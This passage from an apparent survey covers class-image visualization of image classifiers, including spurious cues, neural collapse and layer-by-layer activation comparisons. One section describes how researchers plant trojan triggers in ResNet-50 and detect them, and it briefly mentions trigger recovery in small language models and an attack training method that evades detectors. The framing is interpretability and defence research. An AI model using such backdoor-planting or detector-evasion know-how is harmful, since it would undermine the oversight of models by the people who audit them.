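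*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses a diffusion model to add one suspected cue to a real photograph without adding the object itself. It guides the diffusion model with the part of the class score that comes from a single component of the penultimate-layer activations. Adding only a water jet considerably raised the classifier's confidence in "fireboat", and adding only graffiti did the same for "freight car". The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so one trained normally may rely on these cues to a different degree.

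An ordinary class image mostly shows typical features of the class, which makes unexpected errors hard to notice. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, therefore compared two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and searched a diffusion model's outputs for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; P^f_c(x) - P^g_c(x),$$

an image that $f$ assigns to class $c$ and $g$ does not. They compared CLIP, which classifies by matching images to class names, with a network trained on ImageNet. For "waffle iron", the search produced plain waffles, which CLIP accepted and the other network rejected. For "steel arch bridge" it produced stone bridges, and for "wooden spoon" a spoon on a wooden table. CLIP was apparently responding to parts of the class names. Augustin and colleagues then retrieved real pictures of such scenes from a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them, so the errors were not a product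 of the image generator.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a more recent example, using concept directions instead of a class score. A concept direction is a direction in a hidden layer that researchers fit to a concept such as "boat". The synthetic images for the boat direction contained more water when researchers fit it using labels for whole images than when they used only the part of each image showing the boat.

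### Planted triggers

It is hard to measure how well a method finds natural cues, because nobody knows in advance which cues the network uses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by planting their own cues. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, some of which they had altered or relabelled to make the network associate a trigger with an unrelated class. Security researchers call such a planted association a trojan or backdoor. The network learned twelve trojans, and its accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

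| Trigger | Example | Altered or relabelled images, per trigger | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | elephant skin → "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | fork → "cicada" | about 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The smiley patch is an example of a pattern that is sufficient for a class but rare. Adding it to test photographs made the network classify 95.8% of them as bullfrogs, yet the team had pasted it into very few training images, and the network can recognize real bullfrogs without it.

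The team then used nine synthesis methods to make images for each target class and kept the ten best per trigger. A thousand participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For each method, 100 participants saw only its images, and another 100 saw images from all nine. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and no method worked for the style triggers.

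For methods that maximize a class score directly, much depended on how the program stored the image. Fourier coding showed no convincing success, while images computed by a small network that turns each pixel's position into a colour were among the most useful. Both methods used the same classifier weights and class score, so if a class image shows no trigger, that is poor evidence that the classifier has none.

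Class images did help people more than images of individual hidden units. To choose the units, the team doubled each activation in the penultimate layer in turn, picked the ten units that raised the target class's score most, and made an image for each. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through several units together, and that each of these units also responds to unrelated things.

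Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because networks tend to learn planted associations very strongly and the test's multiple-choice options give hints. But the study covered only twelve triggers, so a method that fails on them could still be useful elsewhere.

A competition the next year used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that an entry by Yun and colleagues beat the previous best result of 49% by training an image generator to produce patches. Contestants also had to guess four secret triggers, such as a spoon that led to "lawn mower" and a carrot that led to "drum". Two of the five entries found all four. One was the patch generator, and the other made no images but used text to find concepts that affected the altered network more than a clean one.

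Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow entered a method close to the basic class image, with weak priors and an extra term that rewards variety, and it found three of the four secret triggers. They noticed that maximizing the class score tended to hide triggers behind the stronger, natural features of the class, and changing the objective only partly solved this. If the target is "drum", the optimization can raise the score a lot by adding drums, without ever producing the carrot that serves as the trigger.

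### Finding a trigger without looking at the image

A class image's score can be informative even if nobody looks at the image. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) maximizes the margin between each class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It starts from 30 random images per class and keeps the largest margin for each class. If the class with the largest margin overall is an outlier among all the classes, the method reports a planted trigger for that class. It needs no photographs and no guess about what the trigger looks like.

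A linear classifier shows why a trigger might produce an unusually large margin. Suppose the classifier gets every training image right by at least $\tau$. An attacker adds a trigger $v$ to an image $x_s$ from class $s$ and relabels it as class $t$. The training set also contains the clean version of $x_s$, so two conditions hold:

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x_s + v) \ge \tau, \qquad (w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau.$$

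Adding them gives $(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then put the target class ahead by $\tau$. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues argue that the effect arises because the network overfits to the trigger, which is nearly the same each time, while photographs of birds vary in species, angle and lighting.

Ordinary features can also hide a trigger from this test. Suppose one class has a weight of 6 for its own ordinary feature and 0 for the trigger, while the attacker's target class has weights of 5 for its own ordinary feature and 3 for the trigger. Among images of intensity 1, the highest possible scores are 6 and $\sqrt{5^2+3^2} \approx 5.8$, so the target class doesn't stand out. If the search avoids the ordinary features, the scores become 0 and 3.

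Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, apply this idea to deep networks. They use ten clean photographs per class to estimate which activations in the last convolutional layer identify the class, then penalize images that produce similar activations. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, against attacks that altered only as many training images as they needed to work. In the attacks below, the trigger affects photographs from one class. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

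| Classifier | Correct with margin alone | Correct with ordinary features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 66% | 96% |
| Patch trigger, plus correctly labelled decoys | 40% | 70% |
| Single-pixel trigger | 68% | 100% |
| Trigger that warps the image | 0% | 20% |
| No trigger | 86% | 96% |

The improvement supports Tagade and Rumbelow's observation that natural features make triggers harder to find. It also means that the best image for finding a trigger looks as little like the class as possible.

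A large margin does not prove that anyone planted a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. It calls trigger inversion, which searches for the input change that activates a trojan, "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions. But networks also pick up "natural" trojans, for example by associating cows with grass. The programme's Ex-Ray tool tries to filter these out by comparing the activations involved in a suspected trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes. Adding it improved existing detectors' accuracy by 2% to 41%. Attackers can also adapt by using a training technique called GRASP, which produces trojans that gradient-based searches miss.

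These searches now extend to other kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) looks for a small change, at most 4 per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255, that pushes many unrelated images into one class of an adapted CLIP model. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the suppression of ordinary class features to language models, and it recovered a three-word trigger phrase much more reliably than other methods. However, its test models are small, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

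### Class images as training data

When the original photographs are private or lost, class images made from the trained network can serve as substitute training data. The DeepInversion experiments described earlier are strong evidence that this can work, since a new network trained only on synthetic images came close to the accuracy of the original.

This is much weaker evidence that a person could learn how the original network works from any one of the images. The new network learned to imitate the original's outputs on a very large set of images, so part of what it learned came from those outputs. It could also use fine patterns that people cannot see. In the smaller experiment with ten classes, even the baseline images brought a new network to nearly four times chance accuracy. A single clear picture of a goldfish may be easy for a person to understand and still be nearly useless as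 a training set.

The two uses call for different images. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) generated a "Madagascar cat" image that contained two cats after 100 steps, three after 200 and four after 500. To get a single object, they gave faster updates to the pixels that most influenced the score and let the image grow outwards from the most active spot. They also fused two classes, such as a fish and a hen, into images that belong clearly to neither. They propose using these images to train a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs, but did not train one in the paper.

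Addepalli and colleagues deliberately fade out the background, reasoning that many classes share it and so it cannot identify any of them. This gives tidier pictures of objects, but the assumption is risky for diagnosis. A method that removes everything except the object could remove the dumbbell's arm or the fireboat's water jet, which a researcher looking for spurious cues needs to see.

### Ten kinds of bell pepper

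A single class image can mislead even if it is perfectly faithful. Many classes have several appearances, and a single optimum either shows only one of them or blends them. For the classifier with $S(x) = \max(3x_1, 4x_2)$, the class image shows only one feature. If the score adds the features instead, so that $S(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, the class image (again with $\lambda = 0.5$) is $(3,4)$. This image contains both features at full strength, even if no photograph of the class does. Similarly, a "bell pepper" image may mix red and green fragments in a way that no real pepper does.

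Multifaceted feature visualization, the method behind the "grocery store" images described earlier, makes a separate image for each appearance, or facet. For bell peppers, Nguyen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers through the network and record the 4,096 penultimate activations for each.
2. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the photographs differ most.
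3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to put photographs with similar activations close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre.
5. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel. Averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200 photographs worked less well.
6. Start gradient ascent on the "bell pepper" score from each of the ten averages, with total variation and jitter as constraints.

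The ten images include a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. All ten were made using the same class score and the same weights, so none of these appearances is necessary for a high score.

Some of the "fishing reel" images show a reel next to a fish or people fishing at sea, and others show a reel on a plain white background. Someone who saw only the image with people might conclude that the network needs an angler to recognize a reel. Applying the same method to the dumbbell class might have produced a cluster of dumbbells without arms. The absence of such a cluster might have supported the guess about the training photographs.

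Some caution is needed in interpreting the facets, because the researchers chose to use ten clusters and a different number would split or merge them. The clusters reflect how the network represents the photographs, but the average photographs supply the initial colours and layout, so some of the red in a red pepper comes from the starting image. Starting from black-and-white versions of the same averages would show how much of the colour the network adds by itself.

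Facets can also reflect oddities in the labels. The network labelled some grocery-store images as fruit, which makes sense because many training photographs labelled "grocery store" show little except rows of apples or artichokes. A network can reasonably give such a photograph a high probability for both classes.

Other methods don't need clusters. One, described in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, is to maximize two classes at once. "Castle" with "candle" gives a castle on fire, while "piano" with "candle" gives a candle on a piano, so the two images show the candle in different forms. Another is to optimize several images together and reward differences between them, but then someone has to decide how different they should be.

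The clustering method also works for hidden units. Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images, or patches of them, that activated a unit most, instead of photographs from one class. In the workshop version of the paper, they report no noticeable facets in the first two convolutional layers. From the third layer on, a unit's facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers they differed in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of object.

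## Why a class target leaves hidden features out

Nguyen and colleagues could picture the facets of a hidden unit because they maximized that unit's own activation. A class image instead maximizes the class score, so a hidden channel matters only through its effect on that score. For the penultimate layer, simple arithmetic shows exactly which combinations of features raise the score and which have no effect on it.

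### One direction out of 2,048

In vector form, ResNet-50's class score is $S_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ holds the 2,048 penultimate activations and $w_c$ holds the class's weights. If gradient ascent could change $h$ freely, it would move along $w_c$ at every step. A class image therefore visualizes one direction in the penultimate layer.

Suppose a penultimate layer has four features, which detect stripes, grass, curves and wheels, and the class "zebra" gives them the weights $(2, 1, 0, -1.5)$. If activations cannot be negative and their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 1, the zebra score is highest when they are $(2,1,0,0)/\sqrt5$, or about $(0.894, 0.447, 0, 0)$. The table compares these activations with plausible ones for a photograph of a zebra beside a jeep.

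| | Stripes | Grass | Curve | Wheel | "Zebra" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | – |
| Best activations for the class | 0.894 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Photograph of a zebra beside a jeep | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The curve detector stays at zero because any activity would use up some of the limited length without raising the score. The wheel detector stays at zero because its activity would lower the score. Both are active in the photograph, but someone who saw only the class image would have no reason to think the layer contained either. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, but this makes little difference. With a weight of 0.01, the curve detector's best activation would be about 0.004.

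Images for other classes would fill some of the gaps, since a "bicycle" image presumably shows wheels, but even 1,000 class images cannot cover the whole layer. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a weight matrix with fewer outputs than inputs always has a null space, a set of directions in which the inputs can change without changing any output. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations and 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 dimensions of the layer affect no class score. At least 1,049 have no effect on the class probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

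These dimensions are combinations of channels, and each channel in a combination may matter to some class. Suppose the four-feature classifier has a second class, "bicycle", with weights $(0, 0, 1, 2)$. The photograph above has a "bicycle" score of 1.46. Another photograph, with activations $(0.75, 0.4, 0.1, 0.68)$, has the same two scores, 0.88 and 1.46. Its curve detector activation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, but differences in the stripe and wheel detectors exactly cancel the effect on both scores.

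The same count applies to the output of ResNet-50's last block, which has 100,352 numbers. The network averages these over positions and then applies the class weights. Both steps are linear, so at least 99,352 dimensions of the block's output have no effect on any of the 1,000 class scores. Earlier layers affect the scores through ReLUs, which are nonlinear, so which directions matter there depends on the image.

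Leaving out a direction that affects no class score is correct if the goal is only to understand the classifier's decisions. But the layer also contains information that those decisions don't use. *NECO* (2023), which introduces a method for recognizing images unlike the training data, notes that the part of the penultimate activation outside the space of the class weights has no direct effect on classification but helps detect unfamiliar images. The 2020 paper on null spaces similarly treats a large component in the null space as a sign of an outlier. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (Seo, Lee and Kwak, 2021) points out that people also use penultimate activations to retrieve similar images and to describe images of classes the network never saw.

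The last layer alone also determines which features the class scores ignore. If someone kept the four detectors and fitted a new output with weights $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, the class image for that output would show curves, even though the hidden layers had not changed.

### Unrewarded features that come along

The four-feature calculation is simplified in that it lets the ascent set each activation separately. A real ascent has to find an image that produces the activations, and a pattern that activates one detector often activates others. Zebra stripes bend around the animal's body, so an image with convincing stripes may well activate the curve detector too.

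Suppose every striped pattern activates the curve detector half as strongly as the stripe detector. With the same limit on total length, the best activations become about $(0.78, 0.49, 0.39, 0)$, and the score falls from 2.24 to 2.05. The curve detector is now active even though its weight is still zero.

In ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues found a channel that was active on the background of a photograph but did not contribute to the response of a later unit that detects ears. A class image may similarly activate many hidden channels that do not contribute to its class score.

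This is a good reason not to claim that class images leave unrewarded features inactive, but the images still reveal little about those features. In the example, the class image would show curves only as they occur in zebra stripes. The curve detector might respond just as strongly to bananas, arches and wheel rims, but none of these would appear, least of all the rims, because the objective penalizes wheels. A viewer also couldn't tell from the picture that curves had no weight.

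The image prior also affects how many unrewarded features appear in the image. A trained generator adds extra content, which probably activates more of the hidden channels that photographs activate. With a weak prior, the ascent can more easily produce the rewarded features alone.

### Features that serve many classes

All 1,000 class scores use the same penultimate channels with different weights. *VisionLogic* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, therefore accounts for what each feature contributes to both the predicted class and competing classes. ResNet-50 has only about two penultimate channels per class, so it could hardly give each class its own detectors for every part, texture and background it needs.

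*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) shows the result of this sharing on photographs. It maps which regions of a photograph count for or against each of a network's three highest-scoring classes. When the three classes are similar, such as three breeds of dog, the maps based on class scores look very similar too. For a photograph of an elephant, the top three classes are kinds of elephant that the network can recognize by much the same features. The maps based on probabilities differ, and they highlight the ears as the crucial difference.

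Images that maximize the scores of three elephant classes would presumably all show much the same elephant. Someone using them to list the network's features would count the trunk, the wrinkled skin and the large ears once per class. Maximizing probabilities instead would remove the repetition by suppressing the shared features, so the trunk might disappear from all three images.

Class images can also make a single feature look like several. If one wheel detector supports "bicycle", "school bus" and "tractor", the three class images show a thin wheel with spokes, a wheel under a yellow panel and a large muddy tyre. The images don't show whether the network has one wheel detector or three. The problem is less obvious with the burrito-and-dog channel described earlier, because nothing in a burrito image or a dog image suggests that the two classes share a channel.

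Comparing class images or maximizing a combination of class scores, as in the "castle" and "candle" images described earlier, might reveal some shared features. Adding the scores of every vehicle class, for example, would probably favour wheels. But combinations of 1,000 sets of class weights cover at most 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot isolate every channel. To isolate one exactly, the combined weights would have to be 1 for that channel and 0 for all others. Averaged over the channels, at most $1000/2048$, or 49%, of the squared length of this target direction lies in the space that the class weights cover. A researcher would also have to read the network's weights to choose the right combination, and someone with access to the weights can maximize the channel directly.

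Some features serve mainly one class, and for these the class image is a fair first guess at what the feature detects. The guess still needs checking, because the class image looks the same whether or not other classes also use the feature.

### An image made by all the layers at once

*The Mind's Eye* (Stergiou, 2021) criticizes most methods for visualizing class features because they do not link inputs to the features that specific layers extract. As a result, they do not show which stimuli a given layer responds to more strongly. Stergiou adds that this matters most in deep layers, because early features are easy to interpret as edges and textures, while deep features mostly do not correspond to single concepts. Stergiou's alternative visualizes the strongest features of a chosen layer without a class target.

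The chain rule explains why the layers are hard to separate. The gradient that changes the pixels is a product with one factor per layer,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = w_c^{\top} J_L J_{L-1}\cdots J_1 ,$$

where the matrix $J_l$ describes how a small change in the input of layer $l$ changes its output. If the gradient were a sum, one could print each layer's share separately. In a product, every factor affects the whole result, and changing any one of them can change every pixel.

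Two tiny networks make the problem more concrete. Both compute the score of the two-pixel classifier, $S = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, but they have different hidden units:

| | Hidden units | Weights to the class score |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | ReLU$(x_1)$, ReLU$(-x_1)$, ReLU$(x_2)$, ReLU$(-x_2)$ | 3, −3, −4, 4 |
| Network B | ReLU$(3x_1-4x_2)$, ReLU$(-3x_1+4x_2)$ | 1, −1 |

Network A has one hidden unit for a bright first pixel and another for a dark second pixel. Network B has no unit for either pixel alone, and its first hidden unit responds to the whole pattern. The two networks give every image the same score, so with the same penalty on the pixels they have the same class image, $(3,-4)$, and it can't show which network produced it. Maximizing the first hidden unit of each network would distinguish them, because the best input would involve only the first pixel in network A and both pixels in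 network B.

Two networks trained separately on ImageNet would never match this example exactly. It shows only that a class image depends on the network's overall computation, and that many different sets of hidden features can produce the same computation. Adding terms for the hidden layers, as DeepInversion does, would make the image depend on more than the score, but it would not show which part of the image belongs to which layer.

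Zeiler and Fergus looked directly at the layers of their network and found textures in the third and whole objects in the fifth. Based on this, one might attribute the fur in a class image to a middle layer and the face to a late one, but the class image adds nothing to what was already known about the layers. Running the finished class image through the network and recording the activations in every layer does provide new information, but only about how the layers respond to one unusual picture, which may be far from the picture that activates any of them most.

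### What happens when a method uses both targets

Some methods put a class and a hidden feature in the same objective. To test for spurious features, Pennisi and colleagues maximized a penultimate-layer feature together with the probability of a class. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* works out how the added class target affects the images.

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a hidden feature. The paper looks for a set of images in which the average activation reaches a required level, and which otherwise stays as close to natural images as possible. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The solution is

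$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ corresponds to a higher required activation. This makes images more common the more strongly they activate the feature. Now suppose that the images must also reach an average of at least $r$ on a second score $f_c(x)$, such as the log-probability of a class or the match with a text prompt. The solution changes to

$$q'(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f_c(x)} .$$

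If $\eta$ is zero, the class has no influence. An ordinary class target is the opposite case, $\beta = 0$, which removes the hidden feature from the formula.

The paper also proves that the second requirement has a cost. If the average activation stays at its old level, the KL divergence between the new set of images and the old one is at least

$$\max_{\eta\ge 0}\Big(\eta r - \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[e^{\eta f_c(x)}\big]\Big).$$

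The expression in brackets is zero at $\eta = 0$, and its slope there is $r - \mathbb{E}_q[f_c]$. So if $r$ is higher than the average class score of the feature's images, some small positive $\eta$ makes the expression positive, and the images have to change whatever method is used. If the images already meet the requirement, the change can be zero.

For example, suppose that a stripe detector responds equally to shirts, awnings and zebras, and that zebras make up 10% of the natural images that activate it. Let $f_c$ be 1 for a zebra and 0 for anything else. Requiring that 90% of the images show zebras costs

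$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76 .$$

The stripe detector is as active as before, so checking its activation would not reveal a problem. But a person who saw the new images would conclude that it detects zebras. If 95% of the original images had shown zebras, that conclusion would have been roughly right, and the requirement would have done no harm.

The paper demonstrates the effect on a feature of DINOv3, the vision network described earlier. It guided an image generator with the feature's activation and with a second score from CLIP, which measured how well the image matched a long prompt describing a great white shark. Four of the resulting images had these scores:

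| Image | Feature activation $s$ | Match with the prompt $f_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 40.8 |

The activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the text score rose from 4 to 41 and the meaning of the images changed. A second experiment replaced the prompt with a reference photograph and rewarded images for matching it pixel by pixel. The images reproduced the photograph more and more closely, again with roughly the same feature activation, so the drift does not depend on language.

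These experiments used a text score and a pixel score, not a classifier's class scores, and steered the images towards one very specific prompt. The two targets would be closer together for a class that normally relies on the feature, and the theorem allows a smaller trade-off in that case. The results show that the drift can be large, but they do not estimate its usual size for ImageNet classes. The last image does activate the feature, so it is misleading only if a viewer takes it as typical.

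According to the paper, class targets are still appropriate for explaining behaviour that depends on a task, such as which spurious features support a label.

### Neural collapse: when the last hidden layer sorts images by class

The arguments about ignored directions and shared features lose much of their force if training organizes the penultimate layer around the classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that it tends to do so. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. Let $\mu_c$ be the average penultimate activation for class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average over all classes. Four trends appeared together:

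1. The activations of all training images in a class moved towards $\mu_c$.
2. The differences $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approached equal lengths, and the angles between them became equal and as wide as possible.
3. The class weights became proportional to these differences, $w_c \propto \mu_c - \mu_G$.
4. The network's decision became the same as choosing the class with the nearest average.

Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse. They prove that the first two trends imply the other two if the last layer is the best possible linear classifier under either of two standard criteria.

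The third trend matters most for class images. If it holds, following $w_c$ means moving from the average activation towards the activation that photographs of the class produce. The first trend would also counter the argument about the 1,048 ignored dimensions. After complete collapse, the training photographs would occupy only 1,000 points in the penultimate layer, one per class. The differences between these points would span 999 dimensions, and the class weights would cover all of them. The training photographs would not vary in the remaining dimensions, so the class images would miss nothing there.

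Even under complete collapse, a class image could leave out some of the layer's features. The weights for a class are proportional to the difference between its average activations and the overall average, so a feature that is as active for the class as it is in general gets a weight of zero. If the curve detector had an average activation of 0.5 on zebras and 0.5 on everything else, it would be active in every zebra photograph but have no influence on the zebra image. Collapse also doesn't determine what individual channels respond to. Its definition allows any rotation of the class averages, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but mixes the channels, so one channel could still respond to several unrelated classes.

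Collapse is also far from complete in large networks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports the ratio of the spread of penultimate activations within a class to the length of the class average, which is about 0.00075 for handwritten digits and about 0.33 for ImageNet. The ImageNet class weights have nearly equal lengths, but the angles between them are unequal, and classes that are easy for the network are further from the others. The paper attributes the difference partly to the difficulty of ImageNet and partly to ordinary training practice. Researchers usually stop training early and crop and recolour the training photographs, whereas Papyan and colleagues trained without such variations for 300 passes through their ImageNet data.

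*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for collapse in ResNet-50 during training of a standard length on two smaller tasks, one using photographs of birds on land or water and the other using celebrity faces. The variation within classes fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, which the paper does not regard as strong evidence of collapse. *MahaVar* (2026) is more positive, noting that the trends towards collapse and the corresponding geometric patterns appear in many networks well before collapse is complete. These accounts are compatible, since a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way probably has class weights that point roughly towards the class averages, while photographs within a class still vary considerably.

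Seo and colleagues provide some direct support for the alignment between activations and class weights. They trained a digit classifier with only two penultimate activations, so that they could plot them directly. Early in training, the activations were poorly aligned with the weights, but later they grouped around the weight direction of their own class. Two dimensions are a very favourable case, though, because the weights of ten classes easily span both and leave no null space where a feature could go unnoticed. For ImageNet, Seo and colleagues tested a weaker property. When they kept only the directions of the activations and weights, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 74.7%. Directions therefore hold most of what the classifier needs, but this does not establish that the activations point along the class weights.

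If collapse reduces the loss, the loss should be smallest in the penultimate layer and grow towards the input. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) summarizes earlier measurements in which the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, decreases from layer to layer. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured this in more detail in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, using three kinds of network and five datasets of small images. The variation within classes mostly fell in the early layers and then levelled off, while the class averages kept moving apart up to the output.

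They also checked, for every layer, how often choosing the nearest class average gave the same answer as the whole network. For handwritten digits, the two already agreed completely in some of the shallower layers. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, they agreed completely only in the last layers. In the earlier layers, the class averages alone could not reproduce the network's decisions, so a picture of a class average would miss distinctions that later layers still use.

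Parker and colleagues did not examine the third trend, the alignment with class weights, because they saw no intuitive meaning for it in intermediate layers. Their results show that hidden layers become more sorted by class, but not that moving along the directions in which they are sorted raises a class score. CIFAR-100 was the exception to the general pattern, because training did not clearly reduce the variation within its classes in the hidden layers. It had by far the most classes of the five datasets, and ImageNet has ten times as many.

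## What measurements show about hidden layers during class visualization

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran finished class images through the network, recorded the activations in every layer and compared them with those of real photographs. They reasoned that cat photographs share features such as paws, so if a network has paw detectors, most cat photographs should activate them, and so should a good "cat" image. If the image reaches a high cat score through other units, it reveals little about how the network processes cats.

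### Comparing activations layer by layer

The network was Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, which has 138 layers if one counts every sub-layer. Geirhos and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*. They took photographs from the validation set and left out any that the network misclassified. In each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of images of three kinds:

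- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a class image and a photograph of the same class

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the activations and compares only their order. It is 1 if two images put a layer's units in the same order from most to least active, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. In a layer of five units, it works like this:

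| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Correlation with photograph A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Photograph B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Synthetic image C | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Synthetic image D | 90 | 2 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.1 |

Image C gets a perfect result although its activations are about ten times as large as photograph A's. Synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so a measure that penalized size would make every class image look abnormal.

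The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and computing one correlation there takes about a third of a second. Comparing all pairs of validation photographs from different classes would have taken roughly 1,800 years, so the team used ten classes and computed only a fraction of the possible pairs.

They then rescaled the results for each layer. If $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ are the average correlations between photographs of the same class and of different classes, and $r_{\text{image}}$ is the average correlation between class images and photographs of their class, the scaled similarity is

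$$\frac{r_{\text{image}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}} .$$

A value of 1 means a class image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A value of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of different classes are to each other.

The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". The low similarity is strong evidence against treating a class image as a stand-in for a photograph of the class in this network's early and middle layers.

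The rise in the last third is unsurprising because a high class score requires penultimate-layer activations that favour the class. Earlier layers are less constrained because many different early activation patterns can produce similar later activations.

A reviewer suggested that the early layers might simply react to anything unfamiliar, so the team tested photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, whose accuracy falls by roughly 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only objects that are not ImageNet classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than class images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although class images may be much further from ImageNet photographs than either dataset is.

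### What the correlation leaves open

The experiment covers one network and one way of making class images, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. They also smoothed the published curve by averaging over seven neighbouring layers, so it is a more reliable guide to the overall trend than to the value at any one layer.

A scaled similarity near 0 means that class images resemble photographs of their own class hardly more than photographs of other classes do, although their activations may still be correlated with those of photographs. Suppose photographs of the same class have an average correlation of 0.50 in some layer, photographs of different classes 0.40, and class images 0.41 with photographs of their own class. The scaled similarity is only 0.1, even though the class images' correlation is 82% of the same-class figure. Small differences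 also have a large effect on the scaled value when the two averages for photographs are close together, so the team left out layers where the gap was below 0.01.

The correlation is also hard to interpret because it compares units position by position. A class image covered in ostrich heads could activate the same channels as a photograph of one ostrich, but in different places, and the correlation would be low. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing would show whether the channels themselves differ.

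Similar activations are only a proxy for shared computation. In the earlier zebra and bicycle example, two photographs had very different curve-detector activations but identical class scores. Two images can also differ only slightly in a layer but get very different class scores, if later layers depend heavily on that small difference. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which studies methods for finding the important parts of a photograph, measures how close a layer's activations stay to their original values, then uses a separate intervention to test which of them the network's output depends on. The same kind of intervention on class images would be stronger evidence of shared computation than a correlation.

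A class image can also mislead even when it activates much the same units as real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs of cows all show grass. A visualization with realistic cows on grass would match the photographs in this way, yet a viewer would think the unit detects cows.

### Would images with realistic hidden statistics do better?

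DeepInversion and VITAL steer hidden-layer activations towards values typical of photographs, so their images might resemble photographs in more layers. Most of the available evidence comes from the penultimate layer. Görgün and colleagues used ResNet-50's penultimate activations to calculate the distance (FID) between each method's images and real photographs. The distance was 422 for Fourier coding, 361 for MACO, 59 for VITAL and 36 for DeepInversion.

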